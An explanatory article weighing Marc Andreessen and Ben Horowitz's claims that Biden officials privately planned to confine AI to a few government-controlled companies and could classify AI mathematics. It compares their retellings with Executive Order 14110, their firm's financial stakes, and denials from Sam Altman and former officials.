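# Tech investors' claims that Biden officials privately planned to restrict AI

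## US AI policy in spring 2024 and the investors who opposed it

In 2024 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz said that officials in President Joe Biden's administration had privately told them the government would confine artificial intelligence to two or three companies under its control and could classify the mathematics behind the technology. Andreessen said the meetings took place in May 2024 and called them "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, disputes the account, according to All Global News's *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. Some critics think the investors mistook a market forecast for a threat.

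### Andreessen, Horowitz and a16z

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, whose browser brought many people onto the web in the 1990s, and later Opsware, a software company that Horowitz ran as chief executive. In 2009 the two opened Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm better known as a16z. Such firms raise money from large investors, buy shares in young companies, and depend on the few that become very big. In spring 2024 a16z said it managed $42 billion in assets, spread over AI, cryptocurrency, health care, games, business software and other fields. The total has since passed $90 billion, according to *a16z*, a profile in Not Boring, a newsletter friendly to the firm.

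That size matters to the dispute because a firm so large needs new companies to be free to grow into giants. In 2015 a rival investor told the New Yorker writer Tad Friend that a16z's funds were too large for the small shares it bought. To return five to ten times their money, the first four funds would need a portfolio worth $240 billion to $480 billion. As Not Boring retells it, Andreessen dismissed the calculation and said the firm was hunting elephants. A rule that fixed the number of AI companies at two or three would leave the firm very few potential giants to invest in.

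By May 2024 a16z had invested heavily in companies that such a rule would threaten. It had led a €385 million investment in the French startup Mistral AI in December 2023, at a valuation of €2 billion, according to its law firm, Latham & Watkins (*Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round*, 2023). It also joined a $6 billion round for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to xAI's announcement, *Series B*. The Associated Press (2024) dated that announcement to May 26, so the deal closed in the same month as the disputed meetings.

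The firm also has a stake in OpenAI, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to Andreessen, which gives no date for the purchase. The group counted more than 142 AI companies in a16z's portfolio by July 2026. It put the firm's spending on federal lobbying between 2023 and 2025 at $6.24 million, covering AI, digital assets and other matters.

Andreessen has also sat on the board of Meta, the owner of Facebook, since June 2008, according to Meta's *Leadership and Governance*. Meta is one of the largest technology companies in the world, so his seat complicates any account of the dispute as startups against giants. On AI rules, though, Meta's interests in 2024 were closer to Mistral's than to OpenAI's because of how it released its models.

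### What the investors had at stake

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access. Mistral and Meta were publishing theirs, and xAI had released the weights of its first model, Grok-1. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open model, and a startup can build a product on one without paying a larger rival for access. The a16z investors Midha, Bornstein and Radovanovic gave this openness as a reason for backing Mistral, a French company, and wrote in *Investing in Mistral* that it was picking up where other labs and big companies had left off.

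Limits on open models would therefore have hurt a16z's investments in the companies that make them and in the many more that build on them. Its OpenAI stake might have become more valuable in a closed market, but on balance the firm had far more to lose than to gain. This financial interest is a reason to check the firm's claims carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

Most proposals for AI rules at the time targeted frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of capability of their day, which are usually expensive to train. Regulators have trouble defining that group in advance because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Developers do know roughly how much computation a training run will take, so regulators can instead use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The rule might require a developer only to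 report its activities to the government, or it might go much further and require a license, meaning the government's permission before the developer trains or releases a model.

Some large companies supported licensing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had backed it in testimony to Congress, with an independent government body issuing the licences, Stars and Stripes reported in November 2023. a16z and its allies saw this as regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to benefit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Startups may be unable to afford the lawyers, audits and safety tests that large companies can easily pay for. a16z later began calling startups "Little Tech" to distinguish them from the large companies.

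The firm made this case to the White House well before the May 2024 meetings. Days after Biden signed his main order on AI, it sent him a letter of protest whose signatories included Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify. Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic "do not speak for the vast majority of people" who had contributed to the industry, and that even a reporting requirement would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, warned against rules that only the largest firms could satisfy.

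Altman's stated position fit the capture theory less well. OpenAI pointed Stars and Stripes to a post in which he supported rules for established companies working on powerful models but warned governments against damaging competition. A critic can answer that such statements are easy to make. Still, the large companies' public statements were mixed, and their support for regulation does not by itself show their motives.

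So the investors already feared that regulation would close the market when they came to Washington in May 2024. They had reason to listen closely for any sign that it would, and perhaps to hear one when an official meant something milder.

### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, had provoked the letter. The Federal Register published the order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It is 36 pages long and covers subjects ranging from visas to veterans' health care. Only a few passages bear on whether the government meant to restrict who could build AI.

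Section 4.2 has the most force. In it Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Examples of these tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model that meets this definition is covered even if it has built-in safeguards.

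These companies had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, how they secured it, who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

Because the Commerce Department needed time to define exactly which models would count, the order set interim compute thresholds:

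| What a developer or owner had to report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model in general | more than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | capacity of 10^20 operations per second |

A cluster at the reporting limit of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the general threshold for models of 10^26 operations. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity, so they would more realistically take several weeks. In effect, the government wanted to know about any single site that could produce a reportable model within about a month. Few startups work on that scale. Of a16z's holdings, xAI, with its new $6 billion, was among the most likely to reach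 it. But the order also required the Secretary of Commerce to keep updating the technical conditions, and an investor could reasonably worry that a later secretary would lower the thresholds without a vote in Congress.

Section 4.2 takes its legal basis from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct private industry for national defence. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, called the act a "wartime authority" on the Washington AI Network podcast in June 2024. Separately, Biden used emergency economic powers to have the Commerce Department propose rules that would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

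In two other passages, Biden asked for advice on rules that did not yet exist. In Section 4.6 he gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend policy on open models. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, asked for comments in February 2024. Its report was due on July 26, so in May the administration was still officially undecided.

The second passage, in Section 4.4, has had less attention and comes closer to what the investors feared. Biden told the Secretary of Homeland Security to report within 180 days on which AI models might help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of those models. That wording could cover licences or limits on publishing weights. The deadline fell on April 27, 2024, shortly before the May meetings. The request did not commit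 the administration to adopting any controls, and it covered only models relevant to such weapons. Still, the president had instructed officials to consider controls on training and publication, and a visitor that spring might well have found them doing so.

The order's competition provisions favour an open market over a closed one. Section 2(b) commits the government to a "fair, open, and competitive ecosystem" in which small developers can keep innovating, and identifies dominant firms' control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data as a danger. In Section 5.3, Biden directed every agency writing AI rules to use its powers to promote competition, and encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider new rules of its own. He also set up a pilot programme to share computing power, data and models with researchers, and told officials running the semiconductor subsidies to widen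 startups' access to data and design technology.

It is unclear how much these provisions helped startups. Much of the language is soft ("as appropriate", "is encouraged to consider"), and one of the few sums attached is a prize fund of at most $2 million for business accelerators. The xAI funding round was three thousand times larger. But an administration with a settled plan to limit AI to two or three companies would have had little reason to give its own agencies a general duty to promote competition.

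The order does not create a licence, ban any model, open or closed, or limit the number of companies. A developer that crossed the threshold had to report, and could then go ahead. Section 4.2 sets no pass mark for the red-team tests and gives the Commerce Department no power to stop a release over bad results. Buchanan made the same point in the June interview, saying of the order's effect on companies, "It doesn't limit what they can develop." But he also described the requirements as stronger than they are in the text, saying that companies had to make sure their systems were safe and had to hand over test information before release. The text requires reports "on an ongoing basis" and does not tie them to a release date.

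Buchanan acknowledged to the Washington AI Network that the White House had no authority to make companies disclose their training data to the public, require more secure AI systems, or mandate labels on AI-generated content. He said the administration was using its executive powers to the full and would at some point need Congress. His remarks could reassure people inclined to trust the administration, because its powers were so narrow, but also worry suspicious investors, because it wanted more.

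The order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with 77 other measures listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The stated reasons concern diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, not AI. According to the Revolving Door Project, Andreessen was among those who had urged the revocation. In a second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31, Trump told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order.

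### Who handled AI in the Biden White House

No single office ran AI policy in 2024. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, had the most central role, overseeing national AI policy according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*. His post made him chair of the White House AI Council, which Biden had created in the same order to coordinate the agencies. The order lists 28 other members, from the Secretary of State to the National Cyber Director, and lets the chair add more. Buchanan, a former Georgetown professor, coordinated the administration's work on AI, according to his Federalist Society biography.

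Other White House offices had their own interests in AI policy. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Reed oversaw the drafting of a memorandum on AI and national security, which was also due on July 26. Lael Brainard led the National Economic Council. Arati Prabhakar was Biden's science adviser and directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy (Hendrix, 2024). According to Buchanan, Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, had pressed everyone to move faster than government usually does. Zients, Reed, Brainard and Sullivan all took part in a White House meeting with AI and data-centre companies that September (White House, 2024).

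Gina Raimondo's Commerce Department, rather than the White House, did much of the work. Its Bureau of Industry and Security had the authority to demand the reports. Its new AI Safety Institute, led by Elizabeth Kelly, wrote the testing guidance. Kelly had come from the National Economic Council, and Reed called her a "driving force" behind the order, according to The Washington Times (2024).

These officials had a larger, less visible staff, and critics have since questioned how some of them were hired. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a senior White House adviser until June 2022, had used a little-known law to hire people with ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Matheny left nearly two years before the May 2024 meetings, so the report is relevant to the staff who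 remained. Andreessen's complaint was partly about staff. According to TechCrunch, he described young officials who were "radicalized" and "out for blood". A remark from a junior aide would be weaker evidence of a government plan than the same remark from Reed or Sullivan, who were senior enough to make it policy.

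## What Andreessen and Horowitz say officials told them

In the fullest version of their account, Andreessen and Horowitz went to Washington in May 2024 to argue that the administration's approach to AI would crush startups. They say officials told them that AI would be limited to two or three large companies, which the government would protect from competition and closely control. Startups would not be allowed into the field, so there was no point in founding or funding them. The investors objected that nobody could restrict the technology this way, because AI is basically mathematics and anyone can learn it. An official replied that the government had once made whole areas of nuclear physics secret and could do so again.

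Altman and former officials dispute this account, which the investors made public in stages. They reported the physics remark about two months after the meetings. The words "two or three companies" seem to have come later, after the 2024 election.

### The first telling, July 2024

In *Trump Vs. Biden*, an episode of their podcast posted on July 16, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the two candidates' technology policies and said which candidate they would support. Fortune reported the next day that they spoke for about ninety minutes and made three main complaints about Biden, over taxes, cryptocurrency and AI.

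Andreessen and Horowitz began their discussion of AI with Executive Order 14110. Andreessen said the government was going to "enshrine basically an OPEC of AI", a reference to the group of oil-exporting countries that coordinates production to influence prices. He then asked whether officials failed to understand what they were doing or were "doing this deliberately to put a cartel in place". The question is odd if, as he says, officials had told him two months earlier that they meant to have only two or three companies. It may have been rhetorical. But as Fortune quotes him, Andreessen infers the cartel from a published order and leaves the officials' intentions open.

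He was much more definite about the physics remark, which answered an argument the investors had made to the White House. They said the government should regulate what people do with AI and leave the technology itself alone. A model is a very large set of numbers with a procedure for multiplying and adding them, so they argued that a rule against certain models would be a rule against certain kinds of mathematics. The investors evidently thought this conclusion was absurd enough to make an official reconsider, but by Andreessen's account the official accepted it.

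Andreessen introduced the officials' reply with the words "This was verbatim". By his account, they said that the government had classified "whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era", that this research had vanished, and that the government was "absolutely capable" of doing the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". Andreessen said he could not tolerate the thought of linear algebra becoming a state secret. Universities teach linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, to first-year students, and it accounts for most of the arithmetic inside an AI model.

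"Verbatim" is a strong word for several sentences repeated from memory after two months. But using it would have been risky if the remark was invented, since anyone else in the room could have contradicted it.

In the same episode, Horowitz spoke about the number of companies in words that differ from the later versions. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes him. He said people in "the inner core of the White House" had a complicated theory of where AI was going, in which startups would not be important and "only a few companies will be able to field big models". Horowitz thought they were wrong, and said they had apparently never heard of distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one and so get much of its ability cheaply. He compared their caution to outlawing cars because somebody might one day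 build one that went 500 miles an hour and couldn't be controlled.

"Will be able to" expresses a forecast, and Horowitz doesn't say in this passage that officials intended to keep the number of companies small. He still had good reason to be alarmed, because an official who expected startups to fail might well have written careless rules, seeing little harm in burdening them.

### "Two or three companies": Joe Rogan's show, November 2024

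Andreessen made the stronger claim on Joe Rogan's podcast on November 26, three weeks after Trump won the election. He called the AI meetings that spring "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in", according to Speak AI's *#2234*, a machine transcript of the show. He said officials had been explaining their plans to the investors.

He first summarized loosely, with phrases such as "full government control" and "this sort of thing". He then said officials had told them that there would be a small number of large companies, which the government would completely regulate and control. By his account, the officials also said "don't even start startups", because the matter was already over and there would be "2 or 3 companies" under government control.

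Legal Insurrection's *Tech Billionaire Tells Joe Rogan the Govt. Plan ‘to Control AI’*, a post on a conservative blog, transcribes the same remarks with only trivial differences, so the machine transcript seems accurate. In the blog's summary, Andreessen walks out of a White House meeting in horror, but in the remarks themselves he mentions no walkout and does not say where the meetings took place.

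Speaking of startups, he said officials told him there was "just no way that they can succeed", a prediction that a sceptical market analyst might also have made. He then quoted them as saying "There's no way that we're gonna permit that to happen", which is a threat, and presented both statements as parts of a single message. If an official said the second sentence, or anything close to it, the investors did not simply mistake a prediction for a policy.

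About eighteen minutes earlier in the show, Andreessen had told Rogan why he thought a government would want such a thing. He made his argument about regulatory capture and added that a large company does whatever the government wants in return for protection. He said this had happened in banking, where the biggest banks grew bigger and the founding of new banks fell to zero after the Dodd-Frank reforms that followed the financial crisis. In AI, he said, the heads of some of the large companies wanted the same bargain, and so did the administration, because a few dependent companies would be easy to censor. He warned that censorship through AI could be a thousand times worse than on social media.

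Andreessen could have made this whole argument from public events, and none of it is testimony about the meetings. He presents the desire for censorship as his own interpretation of the officials, not as something they admitted. Horowitz had given a different interpretation in July, when he described people so worried about a future sentient machine that they would hold back useful products now. Different officials may have had different motives, but neither investor quotes an official explaining why the government should want only two or three companies.

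Rogan also asked which agencies were behind the administration's campaign against technology companies. Andreessen listed the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Trade Commission, two other financial regulators and the Federal Aviation Administration. He mentioned AI only once in that answer, to complain that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had "volunteered" to regulate it. He did not mention the Commerce Department, which ran the reporting scheme under Biden's order, or anyone in the White House. The omission proves little, because the question was broad and he was speaking off the cuff, but the question gave him an easy chance to say who had told him these things.

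He also left the physics exchange out of both his account of the meetings and the longer argument about cartels. The omission is surprising because the exchange was the most memorable thing the investors had reported in July.

### The tellings of December 2024 and January 2025

About two weeks later, Andreessen told both halves of the story together on "Honestly", the podcast of Bari Weiss's news outlet, The Free Press. The episode's page, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, discloses that he and his wife were small early investors in the company. Weiss still pressed him elsewhere in the conversation, asking whether he was a turncoat.

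In this account, the most detailed, Andreessen said the meetings took place in Washington in May. He said officials told him "don't fund AI startups" because the government was not going to allow such companies to exist. Instead, two or three big companies would develop AI, working closely with the government. Officials would wrap those companies in a "government cocoon", protecting them from competition and dictating what they did. Andreessen said as he spoke that he was paraphrasing the line about the cocoon, but people have since repeated the phrase as if an official had used it.

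He said he told the officials that he didn't see how they could lock AI down when universities everywhere were teaching the mathematics behind it. By his account, they answered that the government had taken entire areas of physics out of the open research community during the Cold War, and that it would do the same to the mathematics underneath AI if it decided it needed to.

TechCrunch, summarising the interview, wrote that Andreessen was most scared by what "some" of the officials had said about the government's role, and that he "walked away believing" they endorsed government control. This wording is more cautious than Andreessen's own. It would also fit a meeting where several people spoke, disagreed or thought aloud, and the investors took away a single message.

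In January 2025 Andreessen told the story again to Ross Douthat, a columnist at The New York Times. He said that he and Horowitz had been unable to see Biden and had met very senior people in the White House instead. By his account, these people described a national agenda for the rest of Biden's term and for a second one, in which there would be two or three large companies under direct government control and no startups. They said people would no longer be able to simply found a company, write code and release it on the internet. When the investors asked how the government could ban open-source AI, they received the answer about physics.

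This interview is the first account to mention open models explicitly. Even here, the investors introduced the word "ban" in their question. In Andreessen's account, the officials said the days of freely releasing code were over and took the possibility of a ban seriously in their answer. A visitor could fairly conclude from such a conversation that open models were in danger, but Andreessen does not describe an official announcing that the government would prohibit them.

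Two other long interviews from the same month help explain what concerned Andreessen in May. He told Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution that the break between Silicon Valley and the Democrats began in 2013, well before Trump's first campaign. He was on Facebook's board at the time, and was present at some companies when people first discussed how to define hate speech and misinformation. He said everyone was sure these terms would be easy to define, and the companies then slid towards political censorship. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, he spoke of getting "the government boot off the neck" of the American economy and its technology industry.

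So Andreessen arrived in Washington believing he had already watched one technology fall under political control, and that the early assurances had been worthless. He told Rogan that the same thing was about to happen with AI. That experience may have helped him recognise a real plan early, or it may equally have led him to hear a plan in tentative or hypothetical remarks.

### Horowitz's version in 2026

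Most of these accounts come from Andreessen. Horowitz gave his own in an interview recorded on February 13, 2026, which the interviewer, AWG, published in a newsletter as *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). When AWG asked him about the White House meeting and the reported plans to classify AI research, Horowitz began, "I can tell you what was said."

Horowitz said he had made the mathematical argument himself and had been "trying to be pragmatic". He told the official that AI is math at its core, so a government that restricts models is either outlawing parts of math or telling people they can't do too much of it. The official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and added that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of that work was still classified. Horowitz said his jaw hit the floor. He also said he did not know what had been classified, and his account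 does not establish whether the official was right about the history.

Horowitz's version is shorter, plainer and somewhat milder than the one Andreessen called verbatim. In it, the official says that the government has a power, but not that the research will end or that the government will act against any mathematics it dislikes. AWG asked about "plans" to classify AI, but Horowitz didn't describe a plan in his answer.

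Andreessen and Horowitz also differ on who raised the point about mathematics. Andreessen told Weiss that he had, while Horowitz remembers raising it himself. Both may have raised it, in one meeting or in two, or they may have lost track of who said what after telling the story together many times. The discrepancy only slightly weakens the account, but it is a reason not to treat any version as a transcript.

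### The officials they met

Techdirt quotes Horowitz as saying in July 2024 that he and Andreessen had met Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, his Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, "and so forth". They had also tried to meet Biden and failed.

These officials were about as senior as possible. If any of them had said the government would permit only two or three AI companies, the remark would have been close to a statement of policy.

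Horowitz gave the three names while complaining about access, in a passage that also covers senators, members of Congress and the investors' failed attempts to see the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He did not say that the three attended the same meeting, that AI was the subject each time, or that all the conversations took place in May. Neither investor has attributed the physics remark, the advice about startups or the number of companies to a named person in any of the tellings. Horowitz's 2026 account comes closest, since it describes one man answering one question. If his pronouns are exact, Raimondo did not give that answer, but any man in the White House could have.

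The descriptions of the officials' rank also differ. Andreessen spoke to Douthat of very senior people, which fits Horowitz's list, but he complained to Weiss of a radicalised young staff. Both groups could have been present, as senior officials rarely take meetings alone. Without a name, nobody can tell which group made the most alarming statements.

The investors may have withheld the name because Washington meetings of this kind are usually private, and people who quote their hosts by name do not get invited back. That reason became much weaker when the administration left office in January 2025, but Horowitz was still withholding the name more than a year later.

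### How far the tellings agree

| Telling | Time and place of the meetings | Companies and startups | Mathematics | How the speaker offers the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own podcast, July 2024 (both men) | The White House | Officials think only a few companies will be able to build big models; "OPEC of AI" | The government could classify areas of math, as it did with physics | Physics remark "verbatim"; the rest is description |
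| Rogan, November 2024 (Andreessen) | "This spring" | "2 or 3 companies"; "don't even start startups" | Not mentioned with the meetings | Reported speech after a loose summary |
| Weiss, December 2024 (Andreessen) | Washington, May | Two or three companies; "don't fund AI startups" | The government would classify the math if it needed to | Mixed; "government cocoon" is a stated paraphrase |
| Douthat, January 2025 (Andreessen) | Washington, May | Two or three companies; no startups; an end to freely released code | The same conditional answer | Reported speech |
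| AWG, February 2026 (Horowitz) | The White House | Not part of the answer | "Yes, we can do that" | Quotation |

Four of the five tellings, from both men and over nineteen months, include the same exchange about physics. An investor says that controlling AI means controlling mathematics, and an official answers with the precedent of nuclear physics. The period the official cites varies among the 1940s, the nuclear era and the Cold War, as one would expect from people recalling a conversation. The official always describes what the government could do, or would do under some condition. Neither man reports an official saying that classification was under way or decided. The claim that the administration "planned to classify math" therefore goes beyond what the investors report hearing.

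The claim about how many AI companies there would be changed more. In the July passages that Fortune and Techdirt quote, officials expect few companies to succeed, and Andreessen suspects a cartel. In the November account, officials say there will be two or three companies and that they will not permit others. The advice not to found startups also first appears in November. In December it becomes advice not to fund them, which makes more sense as advice to two investors.

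In July, the two men repeated the physics remark, called it verbatim, and said that it came from the White House. They were explaining why they were endorsing Trump, and an official's flat statement that startups were finished would have been their best evidence. They may have held that statement back because the administration was still in power and a16z still needed to deal with it, but this explanation is less persuasive since they did not hold back the physics remark. They may also have made the point in other words that reporters passed over. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that Andreessen's memory of a forecast became more definite over six months, or that he had come to see the forecast and the threat as the same thing.

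Andreessen's manner of speaking makes it easy to believe that his claims grew stronger as he retold them. He told Rogan that AI censorship was a thousand times more dangerous, and two weeks later he told Weiss it was "a million times more dangerous." He also told Rogan that the Canadian government had responded to protesting truckers by taking their licences, then their insurance, then their children. When Rogan asked about the children, Andreessen said he didn't know whether officials had seized any, and that his point was that a government agency could do so if it wanted. His account of May 2024 may similarly confuse what happened with what could happen.

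### Reasons to believe the account

There are still good reasons to take the investors seriously. Two people say they were present, and in his 2026 account Horowitz doesn't just endorse Andreessen's version but describes his own argument, the answer he got and his reaction to it. They are hardly independent witnesses, since they have worked together for decades, share the same financial interest and first told the story together. But if the physics exchange were made up, both men would have had to take part in the lie and keep it up for nineteen months. Andreessen is in effect the only witness for the stronger claim about companies and startups, because what Horowitz said in July supports a weaker version.

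Andreessen and Horowitz first told this story in mid-July 2024, when Biden was still running for re-election and the officials Horowitz named were all in their posts. Those officials could have answered at once, and a16z's companies would have had to deal with them for another four years if Biden won. The timing also counts in the investors' favour, because people who invent a quotation usually do so when it is less risky. But the investors had a motive to pick out the worst thing they heard and leave out whatever softened it, so the early date is better evidence that somebody said something like this than that the remark was typical of the conversation.

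The content of the physics remark is believable too. A lobbyist trying to make an official look bad would not naturally invent it, because it depends on a specific piece of history and makes the speaker sound well informed. The investors had also prompted it by saying that the government cannot regulate mathematics, and an official with a background in national security might well reply that the government had once done something very similar. He could have meant this as a warning, or as a debating point against an argument he found too clever. Horowitz took it as a sincere statement of what the government was prepared to do. He may have been right, but the words he quotes fit either reading.

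On the number of companies, even the mild July version suggests a real difference of outlook between the investors and the administration. If people near the top of the White House believed that startups would not matter in AI, that belief could shape policy without any secret plan. There is much less evidence that officials also promised to keep startups out. That claim appears late and comes from one man, who sometimes says the wording is his own.

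Any notes that White House aides took at such meetings may eventually help show what officials said. Under the Presidential Records Act, those notes belong to the government, and the public can begin requesting the Biden administration's records in January 2030, although a former president can keep some advice confidential for up to twelve years.

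## Denials, and the view that a forecast was taken for a threat

Until those records open, the evidence against the investors comes mostly from people who dealt with the same administration and recall nothing like what Andreessen describes. Other critics accept that officials said something about a small number of companies, but think the investors misunderstood it. These two objections conflict, because if no official said anything of the kind, the investors had no remark to misunderstand.

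### Sam Altman's denial

Altman answered Andreessen in an interview with Weiss that came out on December 19, 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Andreessen had told the story on the same podcast earlier that month, in an episode The Free Press advertised as covering "how President Biden tried to kill tech and control AI".

Weiss asked Altman about Andreessen's claim about a few protected companies. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," Altman replied, as quoted in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Weiss then asked whether OpenAI and other companies had met officials to discuss such an arrangement. Altman doubted that the administration was competent enough to arrange it. He said companies and officials had met, but no official had ever proposed that only a few companies could build AI and would have to obey the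 government.

Only that last statement is testimony. Altman did not claim to have attended Andreessen's meetings, and he said he didn't know what Andreessen was talking about. His remark about competence is an opinion, and officials can describe plans to visitors even if their administration is bad at carrying them out.

He didn't specify which room he meant, but one meeting is well documented. On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company. They discussed transparency, the testing of AI systems and security against attackers, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023). The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs on Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists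 Zients, Sullivan and Raimondo, the three officials Horowitz later named, among the participants, along with Reed, Prabhakar and Brainard.

So Altman had met the officials who matter most to the dispute, but a year before the May 2024 conversations at issue. He had also spoken several times with Raimondo, whom he singled out for praise, telling Weiss that she "kind of got it". None of this shows what officials said to Andreessen and Horowitz.

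Altman's denial is still some evidence against the claim. If the government had settled on protecting two or three AI companies, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would almost certainly have been one of them, and officials could hardly have directed its work without telling Altman, its chief executive. His ignorance is therefore fairly good evidence against a plan already under way, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that officials were discussing the idea among themselves or that one of them made a stray remark. By Andreessen's account, the agenda stretched into a second Biden term, so officials might not yet have approached the companies.

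Altman also had reason to deny the story whether or not it was true. Confirming it would have meant admitting that OpenAI had discussed shutting out its rivals, at a time when Musk was suing the company. But he had little reason to protect an administration with a month left in office. He told Weiss that it had been "not that effective" and that it should have prioritized building AI infrastructure and a supply chain in the United States. It would be odd for him to complain of neglect if the government had offered him a protected market.

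### What former officials have said

Public replies from former officials seem to be scarce, and those of Sullivan and Buchanan stop short of a denial.

Sullivan spoke to reporters by phone in his last days as national security adviser for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on January 18. The column recounted Andreessen's description of his "absolutely horrifying" discussions, then reported that Sullivan remembered a conversation with a very different tone. Sullivan said Andreessen had told him that a national security adviser naturally thinks about what could go wrong, but should also think about the advantage of having the world's AI applications run on American technology. Sullivan said he found this "a very fair point".

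Sullivan's account confirms that he and Andreessen talked about AI, which supports one part of Horowitz's list, but it does little to settle what officials said. Sullivan gave no date for the conversation and did not say who else was there. He described Andreessen's argument but not what he said in reply. If this was the May meeting, his memory of a civil exchange about strategy is hard to reconcile with officials announcing the end of AI startups, but if it was another occasion, the two accounts don't conflict.

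Other remarks in the same interview would have worried Andreessen more. Sullivan said the government would need "a new model of relationship" with AI companies because private firms now held such powerful technology. He left open whether this would mean safety rules and some government support, or "something more ambitious than that", and said very capable people were still working out the answer. He was speaking eight months after the disputed meetings, about a problem he was handing to Trump's team. But if an official talked this way in May, two investors who already feared a cartel could easily have taken "more ambitious" to mean government control. In that case, they would have mistaken a closer relationship that officials were still considering for a settled plan.

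Axios wrote that its background conversations with senior Biden officials always came back to China, and that the officials were blunt that every move was meant to keep China from winning. A government with that priority would be foolish to cripple its own startups, but it might see an advantage in keeping the most advanced work inside a few companies that it could help guard against spies.

In the summer of 2025 Sullivan gave a much longer interview to Nathan Labenz, host of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Neither man brought up Andreessen's account. Sullivan said that in office he had met the heads of all the frontier labs, as well as investors, academics and technologists who were sceptical of AI. He called the concentration of wealth and power in a few hands "a big risk". He thought the technology was too uncertain for detailed rules, and wanted the government to prepare its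 tools and decide, in dialogue with Silicon Valley, when to use them.

He also admitted to some discomfort that AI was the first technology he could think of that had deep uses in national security but that the government had done so little to create. He gave these answers after leaving office, when it is easy to sound moderate, and they are not evidence about any particular meeting. Still, they are the answers of someone who had not settled on a plan and might well have wondered aloud in front of visitors.

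Ezra Klein of The New York Times interviewed Buchanan in March 2025 and brought up Andreessen. *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, a post on an online forum, reproduces the exchange. Klein summed up Buchanan's position as one of restraint, in which everything was voluntary and the administration had asked only for safety data. This was slightly generous, since Executive Order 14110 made the reports compulsory. Klein noted that Andreessen had plainly criticised the administration, then asked whether the policy debate was about anything if nobody could say what the government should do.

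Buchanan answered the broad question by saying that officials should understand what they are doing before they act, and that a person could expect transformative AI soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He said the administration had restricted chip exports to buy time and had built institutions such as the AI Safety Institute so that its successors could make the later decisions. He didn't mention startups, the number of companies or classified mathematics, but Klein hadn't asked about them, so the omission isn't evidence either way.

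Buchanan's answer does conflict with the second-term agenda that Andreessen described to Douthat. Buchanan coordinated the administration's work on AI, and he said he had no detailed plan for 2027 and 2028, which would have been the last two years of that term. He had an interest in saying so, and neither investor has said he was at the meetings they described. But if the agenda existed, either Buchanan was concealing it or his colleagues had made it without him.

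### A forecast heard as a policy

Daniel Eth, a researcher who writes on AI policy, suggested in June 2026 that officials had predicted that only a few firms would be able to afford the largest models, and that Andreessen and Horowitz had mistaken this prediction for a statement of policy. Otherwise, Eth suggested, the two investors were lying.

The prediction was reasonable in May 2024. Training the largest models took thousands of specialised chips, and developers expected each generation to cost far more than the last. If a next-generation model had cost $1 billion to train, Mistral's entire €385 million funding round would have covered less than half of it. The $42 billion that a16z managed across every field would have paid for 42 such training runs. xAI raised $6 billion that month, which suggested how much a newcomer needed to compete but also showed that a newcomer could raise it.

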